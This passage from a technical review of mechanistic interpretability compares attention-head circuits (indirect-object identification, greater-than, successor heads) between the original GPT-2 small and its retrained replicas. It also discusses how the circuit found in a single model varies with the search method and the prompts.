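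| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | 0.60 |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | 1.31 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | 0.97 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | 0.24 |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | 2.11 |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | Not reported for the class alone |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | 4.07 |

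The last column comes from the minimality tests of Wang and colleagues, in which they ran the circuit by itself and removed further heads. The intact circuit has a logit difference of 2.62 in those tests, although the faithfulness figure of 87% implies about 3.10. Removing the S-inhibition heads reduces the logit difference to almost zero. Removing all three name movers reduces it much less, because the backup name movers remain. Each of the 26 heads met the low threshold of changing the logit difference by at least 1% of the full model's value in some test.

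Wang and colleagues also tested the roles of many heads outside the task. To test whether a head copies names, they took the residual stream at a name, ran it through the head's value and output matrices and then the unembedding, and checked whether the same name was among the top five tokens. All three name movers passed for more than 95% of names, while an average head passed for less than 20%. On repeated random tokens, heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads, and 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five strongest induction heads. The evidence for 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 is weaker, and they call these heads "fuzzy". None of these tests depends on a head's number, so a researcher could run them unchanged on a retrained model.

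### What the S-inhibition heads pass on

The S-inhibition heads could tell the name movers to avoid the word "John", or to avoid the place where "John" first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated these two signals by replacing the heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. For example, swapping the order of the names in the first clause reverses the position signal but leaves the repeated name the same. The average logit difference for each combination was:

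| | Correct position | Reversed position |
|---|---|---|
| Correct name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

These values are close to 2.31·P + 0.99·T, where P is 1 for the correct position and −1 for the reversed one, and T is 1, 0 or −1 for the correct, unrelated or reversed name. The position signal therefore has more than twice the weight of the name signal. It seems to encode the distance between the two "John"s rather than their absolute positions, since adding words to the start of the sentence had almost no effect.

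A retrained model could have the same seven classes of head but rely mainly on the name instead of the position. Whether it had "the same circuit" would depend on how much detail we include when we describe the algorithm.

The list of heads is also an incomplete description of the original because it leaves out the MLPs. Removing every MLP after layer 0 lowered the logit difference to −1.1, which means that the model preferred the wrong name.

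The three-step algorithm also fails to predict what the model does on slightly different prompts. If the sentence "Mary was happy" comes between the trip to the store and John's gift, both names appear twice, so discarding repeated names leaves nothing to output. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) found that the original model still prefers "Mary" in about 89% of such prompts (*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*). Wang and colleagues found 77% on a similar set.

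The published circuit did better than the whole model on these prompts, with a logit difference of 2.72 against 2.12. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers test circuits. Running the circuit alone means averaging out every path outside it, which leaves the second "John" as the only repeated name with a path to the last position, so the test in effect supplies the answer. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention between the second "John" and the second "Mary".

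Nainani and colleagues searched for a new circuit for these prompts and found the same heads with a few extra connections. The heads are therefore a more reliable target to look for in a retrained model than the three-step algorithm, which is only an approximation even in the original.

### Backup and negative heads

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they removed all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over the copying. From these they chose the eight with an effect above 2%, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary. Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 behave much like ordinary name movers, while 10.2 and 11.9 copy both names equally. Head 11.2 attends more to the first "John", and 9.7 attends to the second.

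*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports a somewhat larger loss from removing the name movers, 0.28 out of 2.57, or 11%. Removing the name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, as expected if each group can partly replace the other.

It is less clear that anything switches on. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that such heads respond to the name movers' signal in the same way all the time, and that ablation merely reveals it. In this account, a head's contribution to the right answer is roughly a straight line:

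E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the signal from the earlier component. It is 1 in a normal run, 0 when the signal favours neither answer and −1 when it favours the wrong one. Suppose a backup head has own = 0.5 and γ = −0.5. It contributes nothing in a normal run and 0.5 when λ is 0, though the rule it follows has not changed. On the indirect-object task, seven of the ten heads that the researchers' intervention could reach fitted such a line, all with a negative slope. The other three did not fit, so this may not be the whole explanation.

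The negative heads do more than suppress names. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text. If earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to that word and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again, and suppressing it helps the model predict "war". This behaviour accounts for at least 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

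On the indirect-object task, the name movers predict "Mary", so the negative heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend to "Mary" and lower its logit. When the name movers are removed, the negative heads have less to suppress and lower the logit less. McDougall and colleagues found that this explains 39% of the compensation for the missing name movers. The backup heads work differently, attending less to a name that the name movers are already copying and more to it when the name movers stop.

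A replica trained without dropout might still have backups. Wang and colleagues guessed that backups exist because the original was trained with dropout, which would reward a model for tolerating missing parts. But *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that later layers partly compensate for the loss of many heads in Pythia-1B, and according to McDougall and colleagues, the Pythia models were trained without dropout. Gong and colleagues also found signs of backups in eight models outside the GPT-2 family.

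A retrained GPT-2 small will therefore probably have backup heads of some kind, but how many a researcher finds depends heavily on the cut-off. Backups make up 8 of the 26 heads in the published circuit, so a replica's list of heads might well be longer or shorter even if the replica worked exactly like the original.

### The test on the five replicas

He and colleagues did not try to reconstruct the whole circuit in each replica. They looked for the smallest set of heads that carries the answer at the last word, using pairs of prompts that differ only in which name is repeated:

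1. Run the model on the second prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", and store the output of every head at the final "to".
2. Run it on the first prompt, in which John gives the drink, and replace the outputs of a chosen set of heads at "to" with the stored ones.
3. Count a success if the model now gives "John" a higher logit than "Mary".

The set's success rate is the share of prompt pairs for which this works. Circuit size is again the number of heads in the smallest set with a success rate above 0.9.

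The prompts came from 12 templates filled with 149 first names, and He and colleagues used the same design for all six models. They tested each of the 144 heads and all 10,296 pairs of heads on 2,048 prompt pairs. To test larger sets of heads, they took the 14 with the largest individual effects in each model and tried all 16,384 combinations, which required 33.6 million interventions per model.

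| Model | Accuracy | Best single head | Best pair | Best three | Circuit size | Smallest set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.6% | 0.07 | 0.466 | 0.905 | 3 | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 0.42 | 0.963 | 0.997 | 2 | 8.4, 10.10 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 0.38 | 0.907 | 0.992 | 2 | 8.0, 10.7 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 0.48 | 0.975 | 0.999 | 2 | 8.7, 10.5 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 0.31 | 0.905 | 0.990 | 2 | 8.6, 10.0 |
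| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 0.29 | 0.956 | 0.997 | 2 | 8.7, 9.0 |

These circuit sizes are exact for the 2,048 prompt pairs. No pair of heads is sufficient in the original model, but exactly one pair is sufficient in each replica.

The result for the original model agrees well with earlier work. All three heads in its smallest set are S-inhibition heads. Wang and colleagues had found that replacing the outputs of all four S-inhibition heads with outputs that pointed to the other name changed the logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16. Of the 14 heads with the largest individual effects, 11 are in the published circuit, although He and colleagues used different prompts and a different method.

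The smallest set contains no name movers, although these heads write the answer. This is probably because swapping the S-inhibition heads redirects all the name movers at once, including the backups. Swapping one name mover changes only what that head copies, and the others still copy "Mary".

### Why layer 8 keeps appearing

The smallest set in every replica includes one head from layer 8, and so does the original's, which has two. To judge whether this could be a coincidence, suppose the two heads in each replica were a random pair from the 144. The probability that at least one of them was in layer 8 would be

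1 − (132 · 131) / (144 · 143) ≈ 0.16

The probability of this happening in all five replicas is 0.16⁵, or about 1 in 10,000. But nobody predicted layer 8, and the same result in any other layer would have been just as striking. Multiplying by the 12 possible layers raises the probability to about 1 in 800.

This calculation makes the result look more surprising than it is, because some heads have no realistic chance of being in the set. A head in layer 0 cannot carry the answer at the last word, since no earlier head has detected which name is repeated. A head can also have a large effect by redirecting heads in later layers, but only if those layers contain suitable heads.

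If only layers 7 to 10 are suitable, there are 48 candidate heads, and a random pair includes a layer 8 head 44% of the time. The probability that all five pairs include one is then about 1 in 60, or 1 in 15 if a match in any of the four layers would have counted. That would be only mild evidence that training favours layer 8 over its neighbours.

The narrower range needs its own explanation, however. The main route through the circuit takes three steps: find the repeated name, pass this information to the last word, and copy the other name. These steps need only three successive layers, so the model could in principle finish by layer 2. Yet all ten heads in the replicas' smallest sets are in layers 8 to 10. If ten heads were placed at random in five pairs, the probability of this would be less than one in a million. This is very strong evidence that the decisive heads form in late layers,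 though the evidence for layer 8 in particular is only suggestive.

The five replicas may agree with each other partly because they share a training recipe. That cannot be the only reason they resemble the original, which was trained with a different recipe and still has two of its three heads in layer 8.

### Why the original needs one more head

All five replicas have a circuit size of two, and the original has a circuit size of three. This difference is less clear-cut than it looks, because the best pairs in seeds 49 and 343 only just pass the threshold, with success rates of 0.907 and 0.905, and the original's best set of three also only just passes. With a threshold of 0.91, the circuit sizes would have been four for the original, three for seeds 49 and 343, and two for the other three replicas.

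The gap in success rates is larger. The best pair of heads switches the answer in 47% of prompts in the original, compared with 91% to 98% in the replicas. The original also has the lowest success rate for single heads and for sets of three, so reaching any given threshold takes at least as many heads in the original as in each replica. S-inhibition is apparently spread more evenly across heads in the original, while two heads account for most of it in each replica.

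OpenAI's training recipe could be the reason, since it used different text and did not reduce the attention scores in later layers. With only one model from that recipe, we can't tell whether its result is typical. The size of the gap makes chance less likely than the one in six calculated earlier, because the replicas' best pairs are all within seven percentage points of each other and the original's is 44 points below the worst replica's. But five models are too few to show how often an unusual run occurs.

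### Ten runs of Pythia-160m

The Pythia-160m results show how unusual a run can be. He and colleagues gave all ten runs, which differ only in their seeds, the same task with 1,000 prompt pairs:

| Circuit size | Runs | Accuracy | Best single head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seeds 2 and 8 | 97.9% to 99.1% | 0.98 to 0.99 |
| 2 | Seeds 1, 6, 7 and 9 | 96.0% to 98.9% | 0.61 to 0.89 |
| 3 | Seeds 3, 4 and 5 | 90.6% to 98.6% | 0.24 to 0.75 |
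| 5 | The original Pythia run | 97.0% | 0.29 |

The sizes of one, two and three are exact for these prompts. In the run with a size of five, no pair of heads is sufficient, but the search could have missed a sufficient set of three or four.

In seed 2, a single head switches the answer in 99.4% of prompts, while in seed 5 no head does so in more than 23.6%, even though the two models are almost equally accurate. Among the ten runs, 78% of pairs differ in circuit size. In a model of this shape, the seed alone can therefore easily produce a difference of one head, like the one between the original GPT-2 small and its replicas.

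The Stanford replicas are much more alike than the Pythia runs. The scores of their best single heads range only from 0.29 to 0.48, and all five replicas have the same circuit size. If circuit size in GPT-2 small varied as it does in Pythia, five runs would all match only about 1% of the time. So the seed seems to matter less under the Stanford recipe than under Pythia's. The two recipes differ in architecture, text, tokeniser and training length, and no experiment has separated the effects of these differences.

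The original model's extra head has two possible explanations. If OpenAI's training recipe produces runs as consistent as Stanford's, the recipes probably lead to different circuits. If its runs vary as much as Pythia's, the original may be one of those that spread the task over more heads.

Small circuits are also weak evidence that two models share an algorithm. He et al. ran the same kind of test on seven instruction-tuned models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, and seven or fewer heads were enough to switch the answer in each. Many different models seem to pass the answer through a few heads at the last word.

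### What the replicas' heads do

He et al. did not determine what type of head each replica uses. In the original, the smallest set consists entirely of S-inhibition heads. In the replicas, the layer 8 head might be an S-inhibition head and the later one a name mover. Both could also be S-inhibition heads, with the name movers in later layers, or the replicas might use a kind of head that the original lacks.

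Matching head numbers are not good evidence that a head has reappeared. Seed 343 has heads 8.6 and 10.0, which are an S-inhibition head and a name mover in the original, but both matches could easily be chance. Two of the original's S-inhibition heads are in layer 8. If the layer 8 head in each of the five replicas had a random number, at least one would match one of those two about 60% of the time. A match in layer 10 is even weaker evidence, because the published circuit includes half of the heads in that layer.

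Head numbers can be misleading when comparing seeds. The second head in seed 49 is 10.7, which is also the label of the best-studied negative head in the original model. Swapping in a negative head's output should lower the logit of the other prompt's answer and make the test less likely to succeed. Swapping in the output of seed 49's head 10.7 makes the test more likely to succeed, so this head almost certainly has a different function.

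The test also does not cover the earlier stages of the circuit. Duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads act at "went" and the second "John", but He and colleagues swapped outputs only at the final "to". This leaves out 9 of the 26 heads in the published circuit. A replica could find the repeated name using duplicate-token heads without induction heads and still get the same result.

The test also does not separate the two signals that Wang and colleagues found, the repeated name and the position of its first occurrence, because changing the giver from John to Mary reverses both. A pair of heads that passed on only the name could therefore do as well on the test as a pair that passed on only the position.

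There is also a little evidence about negative heads. In discussing why these heads form, McDougall and colleagues mention that the strongest ones they found were in GPT-2 small and "the Stanford GPT models", but they do not give scores for the Stanford models or say how many they tested. They also found copy suppression in GPT-2 medium, and a weaker form in Pythia.

One of their proposed explanations would apply to the replicas. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, which may bias the model toward predicting the current token again. Negative heads could form to suppress this bias. The Stanford models also use a single matrix, unlike the Pythia models, which fits the difference in the strength of their negative heads. McDougall and colleagues call the idea speculative, and it can't explain why Pythia has such heads at all. Still, it would be surprising if none of the replicas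 had a negative name mover.

Nobody seems to have published a full reconstruction of the circuit in any replica. A useful first step, which would take much less work, is to test the ten heads that He and colleagues identified by measuring how strongly each attends from "to" to each name and applying the copying test of Wang and colleagues. An S-inhibition head should attend mainly to the second "John", and a name mover should attend to "Mary" and copy her name. Path patching from those heads to earlier words would then show whether the replicas detect the repeated name in the same way as the original.

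## The greater-than circuit and successor heads

The indirect-object circuit relies mainly on attention heads, whereas in the greater-than circuit the heads only pass the start year to MLPs, which do the comparison. Successor heads perform a related function, and one of them, head 9.1, is also part of the greater-than circuit in the original GPT-2 small. Nobody seems to have published a test of either mechanism on the GPT-2 small replicas.

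### How the original compares years

Hanna and colleagues used prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", varying the noun among 120 options and the start year between 1102 and 1798. They left out years such as 1700 because GPT-2's tokeniser encodes them as single tokens, so the token "17" followed by the token "00" would never occur in ordinary text.

Across 10,000 prompts, the valid end years had on average 81.7 percentage points more probability than the invalid ones. If two-digit years took all of the probability, that would put about 91% on valid years. A model that always answered "99" would do even better on this measure, so Hanna and colleagues added a second one, cutoff sharpness. For a start year YY, it is

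p(YY + 1) − p(YY − 1)

and it averaged 6.0%. The probabilities fall again 15 to 20 years after the start year, which may reflect how long wars and dynasties usually last in the training text.

To find the circuit, they used path patching with a second set of prompts in which every start year ended in 01. The original seems to work in three steps:

1. At the position of "32", MLPs 0 to 3 and heads 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 prepare a representation of the number.
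2. Heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8, 8.11 and 9.1 attend from the final "17" to "32" and carry the number to the final position.
3. MLPs 8 to 11 raise the probability of the years after 32.

The output of the heads in the second step favours "32" over every other token in the vocabulary. Induction would produce this, because "17" has already occurred in the prompt and "32" came next. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are also induction heads in the indirect-object circuit. Copying alone would predict that the war ended in the year it began, so the MLPs have to turn "32" into "anything above 32".

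The four MLPs contribute in different ways. Hanna and colleagues corrupted each MLP's direct path to the prediction and its indirect path through later MLPs, then measured how much performance fell.

| MLP | Fall from direct path | Fall from indirect path | Effect on the end years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 39% | Marks the start year, without separating later from earlier years |
| 9 | 28% | 32% | Raises years after the start year |
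| 10 | 56% | 16% | Raises years after the start year |
| 11 | Not reported | None possible | Raises roughly the first 50 years after the start year |

The probability difference was 72.7%, roughly nine tenths of the full model's, when the second and third steps were left intact and the rest of the model received the 01 prompts. It was 71.5% when the circuit also included the first step and everything outside the circuit was corrupted. In both cases, the cutoff was slightly sharper than in the full model.

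Other sets of components also work to some degree. Hanna and colleagues tested other circuits of similar size and location, and performance was very low if no path ran from the year through a head and an MLP to the output. With at least one such path intact, performance improved with each further component shared with the original circuit. A retrained model could therefore lack several of these heads and still do the task in much the same way.

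### Why no single neuron does the comparison

Hanna and colleagues also looked inside MLP 10, where most of the 3,072 neurons had almost no effect on the task. The output weights of a neuron fix which tokens it favours, and its activation only sets how strongly. Its contribution to the logit of end year y is therefore a product:

a(YY) · w(y)

Here a(YY) is the neuron's activation for that start year and w(y) is its fixed effect on the end year. A neuron might always make late end years more likely and be more active when the start year is late, but it cannot move the cutoff from 32 to 57, because w does not change.

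Several neurons together can approximate greater-than. The ten most important neurons in MLP 10 produce a rough version, and the top 100 or 200 produce a clearer one. An exact step at each of the 97 possible start years would take close to 100 neurons, since each neuron adds only one product of its activation and its fixed output weights. Many different sets of these products can add up to nearly the same table of effects across start and end years, so two retrained models could have MLPs that affect every end year in the same way without having any matching neurons.

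### What remains uncertain about the mechanism

The internal representations of the start years lie in numerical order along a curve, both in the outputs of the relevant heads and in the input to the MLPs. But the MLPs may not use this order, since removing the dimensions that contained it made little difference. Erasing all the year information that a linear method could extract from the heads' outputs lowered the probability difference only from 81.7% to 64.7%.

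Hanna and colleagues leave open whether the MLPs compare numbers or look up memorised lists of later years, but suggest something in between. The circuit also works on prices and on the prompt "The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17", but it operates in some cases where it shouldn't. When GPT-2 is given the year a war ended and has to complete the year it started, it still favours later years. It makes the same mistake with years BC. Given the prompt "1732 is smaller than 17", it uses other components and repeats "32".

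A newer analysis of the same weights, Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, gives a somewhat different account. It approximates the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network that represents their computation as a small number of active features. Some of the most influential features promoted large numbers but depended little on the start year. One could promote 62 even when the start year was 90. This may be partly because Goodfire chose the features using a single prompt, with the start year 1711. Still, two methods can give different results for the same model, so a comparison of replicas would need to use the same method throughout.

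### How successor heads work

Successor heads turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "3" into "4". In *Mechanistically interpreting time in GPT-2 small*, Gould, Ho and colleagues studied prompts like "If today is Monday, tomorrow is". They multiplied each head's output by the unembedding matrix to see which days it favoured. Head 9.1 was the only one that ranked the right day above the other six in all seven prompts.

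The head gave the named day only 21% of its attention on average, and most of the rest went to a marker at the beginning of the text. Forcing it to attend only to the day improved the model's answers. Its attention also depended on the word "tomorrow", which earlier layers had begun to predict. When Gould and colleagues strengthened that prediction by adding five times the word's unembedding vector to the residual stream, attention to the day rose to 59%. Subtracting the same vector reduced it to 3%. The head's attention to a day is therefore separate from what it does with that day.

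Some of the same researchers went on to develop a test that ignores attention altogether. As *Successor Heads* (2023) describes it, the test uses only the weights that determine what a head writes. For a token t and a possible answer u, it calculates

s(t, u) = Uᵤ · O · V · m(t)

where m(t) is the representation of t after the first MLP, V and O are the head's value and output matrices, and Uᵤ is the unembedding vector of u. The successor score is the share of tokens for which the highest-scoring answer is the next item. If a head gets five of the seven days and ten of the twelve months right, its score is 15/19, or 0.79.

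Ameisen and Batson (2024), in *Circuits Updates*, ran a close variant of this test on an 18-layer model at Anthropic. They tested numerals, number words, Roman numerals, letters, days and months, and allowed any item from any of these sequences as an answer. The best head scored about 80% and the next about 60%. Many of the second head's errors were items from a related sequence.

A high score shows that a head can increment, but the model might never use it for that. Ameisen and Batson therefore replaced each head's output with its average while the model read sequences such as "1 2 3 4 5". The three best successor heads ranked first, third and fifth in their effect on the right answer. The heads ranked second and fourth were much earlier in the model and had low successor scores, but they may have helped the later heads find the right item.

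### Mod-10 features and the role of the MLPs

Successor heads can handle many sequences because the model represents an item's position partly independently of the type of sequence. *Successor Heads* identifies "mod-10 features", directions in the representation that depend on the item's position modulo 10. The numbers 3, 13 and 23 share one of these features, and a head can add one by mapping it to the feature for 4, 14 and 24. Adding or subtracting these features changes the head's output.

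Mod-10 features can't be all that a successor head uses. The last digit doesn't distinguish 13 from 23, and going from 39 to 40 changes the tens digit as well. For the same reason, these features would not be enough for greater-than, which has to treat 41 as larger than 39. Finding them in a replica would be evidence about successor heads but would provide little evidence about how the replica compares years.

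A successor head alone is not enough to continue a sequence. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2023) studied the original GPT-2 small on sequences of numerals, number words and months. Removing head 9.1 from the circuit lowered performance by 28% to 43%, while removing MLP 9 lowered it by more than 90%. Lan and colleagues proposed that head 9.1 helps emphasise the next item and that MLP 9 does most of the calculation.

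Gould, Ho and colleagues instead explained MLP 9 as mainly lowering the logit of the day already named. The performance measure used by Lan and colleagues does not distinguish between the two explanations. It is the logit of the next item minus the logit of the last one, so after "1 2 3", an MLP that only lowered the logit of "3" would improve the score just as much as one that raised the logit of "4".

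### What researchers have tested in retrained models

The closest direct evidence comes from Stanford's replicas of GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers. *Successor Heads* reports mod-10 features in the replica trained with seed 81, called celebrimbor, and also tracks the successor score during training in a medium replica. This is evidence that the mechanism can form again in a GPT-2 model trained from scratch, but one success is compatible with almost any rate of recurrence. Even if only one training run in twenty developed these features, a study of a single run would have a 5% chance of finding them.

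*Successor Heads* reports that GPT-2 large has no successor head, although smaller and larger models from other families do. A model can evidently learn to predict text well without a successor head, or at least without one that the weight-based test can detect.

The nearest evidence for the greater-than circuit comes from Pythia. Tigges and colleagues tested models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, each trained from its own initial weights, and all but the smallest reached about the same performance. In the models up to 2.8 billion parameters, path patching confirmed that the circuits included the expected types of head. However, the study compared model sizes rather than seeds. Pythia also cannot have exactly the same circuit as GPT-2 small, because GPT-2's MLP 9 uses the output of head 9.1 in the same layer, and Pythia runs the attention heads and MLP of each layer in parallel.

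No paper seems to report results on the greater-than circuit or successor heads in the five GPT-2 small replicas, though such results may exist in a code repository.

### Inferences about the GPT-2 small replicas

The replicas can very probably do the greater-than task, since Pythia-160m can. Induction heads probably also help bring the start year to the last position, because they form reliably and the prompt suits them. Both claims are inferences, as are the other predictions here.

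It is less certain that MLPs would then do the comparison. A successor head turns "Monday" into "Tuesday" with its value and output matrices alone, and a head could in principle learn to turn "32" into a preference for all later years in the same way. The original circuit divides the work between heads and MLPs, but the architecture does not require this. A replica that did the comparison in its attention heads would produce the same behaviour with a different algorithm.

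If MLPs do the comparison, most of the neurons involved will probably differ between replicas, since so few recur. But the ten most important neurons in MLP 10 may not be typical. Some of the neurons that do recur raise the probability of years, so a few of the circuit's neurons might have counterparts.

It is hard to predict which layers the circuit would occupy in a replica. Six of the seven heads that carry the year are in layers 5 to 8, within the range where heads match worst between replicas. The MLPs that use the year must come after at least some of these heads, but they could start in layer 6 or layer 9 without changing the algorithm.

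Successor heads probably recur as a type in at least some of the replicas. They have appeared in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models, in Anthropic's 18-layer model, and probably in the Stanford medium replica with mod-10 features. Their positions vary widely:

| Model | Layers | Where the successor heads are |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 small | 12 | Layer 9 |
| Pythia-160m | 12 | Layer 5, then layer 11 late in training |
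| Anthropic's model | 18 | Layers 10, 11 and 13 |
| GPT-2 large | 36 | None found |

Pythia-160m's main successor head was in two very different layers at different points in one training run, so there is little reason to expect a replica's successor head to be in the same layer as the original's. The same is true of the previous-token heads that Trott studied.

### Tests that would decide each case

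The simplest test is to run the prompts of Hanna and colleagues on all five replicas. The replicas use the same tokeniser as the original, so the prompts need no changes, but the code must include Stanford's extra division of the attention scores. The probability difference and cutoff sharpness would show whether each replica does the task. A second test would use prompts that give the end year and leave the replica to predict the start year. If a replica wrongly assigns more probability to later years, as the original does, it probably also has a mechanism that responds to the general form of the prompt.

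To look for successor heads, a researcher can calculate the successor score of all 144 heads in each replica. The extra division doesn't affect this score, which ignores attention. On a 100-item test, the best of 144 heads that chose answers at random would typically get four or five right. Real heads might do better than this by favouring nearby numbers, so it would help to check that a head's successor score is much higher than its "predecessor score". Averaging out the best heads on ordinary sequences would then show whether the model relies on them.

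If all five replicas had successor heads, that would be good evidence that more than half of such runs develop them, since five out of five would happen only 5% of the time at a true rate of 55%. The layers of these heads would also be informative. If each replica's best successor head were equally likely to be in any of layers 6 to 11, the chance of three or more of the five being in layer 9, as in the original model, would be about 4%.

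The test of the greater-than circuit itself needs path patching:

1. Run the replica on a prompt with the start year 1732 and on the same prompt with 1701, and store the activations.
2. For each head, send its output from the 1701 prompt at the last position to the later MLPs only, and measure how much the probability difference falls. This identifies the heads that give the MLPs the start year.
3. For each of the 12 MLPs, corrupt its direct path to the prediction in the same way.
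4. For every MLP that matters, record its effect on all 100 end years for each of the 97 start years.

The search should cover every layer, since looking only at MLPs 8 to 11 would assume the circuit is at the same depth as in the original model. It should also measure each attention head's direct effect on the end-year predictions, in case a replica makes the comparison in its heads.

Comparing the tables from the last step between replicas doesn't require matching any neurons. If the late MLPs of two replicas both favour the years after the start year, but their most important neurons are active on different prompts, the same computation has recurred using different neurons. If the neurons also match, the replicas are more similar than the general results on neurons would suggest.

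## How much circuits vary within a single model

Running these tests on the five replicas would almost certainly produce five different circuits, but some of the differences would appear even if a researcher tested the same replica twice. For indirect-object identification in the original GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues list 26 heads, while He and colleagues need only three. Both results can be right, even though the weights are identical, because the two teams asked different questions.

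The circuit found in a single model can vary with the search method, the prompts, the cut-off for including a component, and the point in training at which the developers saved the weights. A difference between two models is therefore evidence about retraining only if it is larger than the variation within each model.

### Methods and prompts

Every faithfulness score depends on what replaces the components outside the circuit, which could be zeros, averages or outputs from another prompt. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders drew attention to this problem in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024). Changing the replacement can reverse the ranking of methods for finding circuits, as Seth, Gosalia and colleagues note in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). Two teams could therefore each pick the best method by their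 own score and find different circuits in the same weights.

The search algorithms also differ. ACDC (automatic circuit discovery) tests the connections between components one at a time, removing each one that barely affects the predictions. EAP-IG, which Tigges and colleagues used, estimates the effect of every connection from gradients, and the researcher keeps those with the highest scores. EAP-IG is much faster, but because it scores each connection separately, the selected connections may not form a complete path from input to output.

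*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared ACDC and EAP-IG on a copying task. In Pythia models larger than 160 million parameters, ACDC circuits kept 79% to 99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size kept 2% to 15%. On a benchmark of other tasks, a version of EAP-IG had the best average score, so neither algorithm is better for every purpose.

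How much the prompts matter depends on what changes. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, studied how the original GPT-2 small and three larger models distinguish people from things. After "The bridge was inspected by the", a model should favour nouns such as "engineer", and after "The bridge was flooded by the", nouns such as "storm". Three searches on different random samples of these prompts found circuits with a Jaccard overlap of 0.8 to 1.0. (Overlap is meaningful here because all three searches used the same weights, so the labels refer to the same components.)

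Punzo and colleagues then dropped the final "the" and used names instead of ordinary nouns as the possible answers. The circuits they found for this version overlapped with the first ones by about 0.4 to 0.7. In GPT-2 small, the first circuit recovered 53% of the full model's effect on the new version, while a new circuit recovered all of it. Two researchers could therefore both study "animacy" in GPT-2 small and find circuits that differ in a large share of their connections.

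Different sentence templates can also produce different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that Franco and colleagues (2026) found systematic differences of this kind in GPT-2 small with indirect-object prompts. A comparison of replicas should therefore use the same mixture of templates for every model, as He and colleagues did.

The word "seed" often causes confusion in this literature. Punzo and colleagues drew their three samples using random seeds 0, 1 and 42, but these seeds only selected prompts. When a paper describes a circuit as "stable across seeds", it may mean only that the search gives similar results on different prompts, which is not evidence that the circuit would survive retraining. Seth and colleagues more clearly describe circuits as stable "across data resamples". Readers can usually tell which kind of stability a study tested by checking how many separately trained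 sets of weights it used.

### Many circuits for one computation

There might be no single correct circuit, even for a perfect search to find. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) trained networks on logical functions, keeping the networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. According to a summary by Bayat Makou and colleagues, several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour without error, one circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could fit the same network. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with the size of the network.

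This problem is called non-identifiability, and it differs from measurement error. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, another 2025 paper by Méloux and colleagues, studied measurement error and found that gradient-based scores vary widely from one input to another. Averaging over more prompts should reduce that variation, but it will not reveal which of two circuits is right if both satisfy the criteria equally well.

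A simple example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a computation needs 10 essential connections, plus one connection at each of 10 other places where any of three would do. A search that keeps only what it needs can return 3¹⁰ = 59,049 different circuits, each with 20 connections. Two searches that choose at random will agree on the 10 essential connections and on about 3.3 of the others, so their average overlap will be roughly

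13.3 / (20 + 20 − 13.3) ≈ 0.5

Half of the connections in the two circuits combined appear in only one of them, even though the model and its computation are identical.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found a similar pattern in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five random tokens, a target token, ten unrelated tokens and then the first five again. The model had to predict the target, which is induction with a longer match. They took the tokens from one of four frequency bands, ranging from common to rare, or from a mixture of all four. With three samples for each condition in each model, they extracted 75 circuits.

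The circuits seemed to show that the models handle rare and common tokens differently. Their connections differed, and the circuits for rare tokens were systematically larger. But further tests suggested that the computation was the same:

- Connections that the search had selected for only one frequency band also improved performance on the others.
- In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.
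- Internal activations were interchangeable between bands.

Repeating the search with new tokens from the same band also produced different connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues call the apparent difference between bands "phantom specialization".

To check whether their tests could have found a difference if one existed, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy a token from the prompt or ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer, depending on a cue. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the usual procedure then detected the difference. It could still have missed small effects in the Pythia models, or specialisation at particular token positions.

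The way researchers evaluate a circuit can also hide this variety. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of any component in the circuit, even if the search selected only a few of them. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Two circuits with quite different connections might both pass such a test because of connections that neither search selected.

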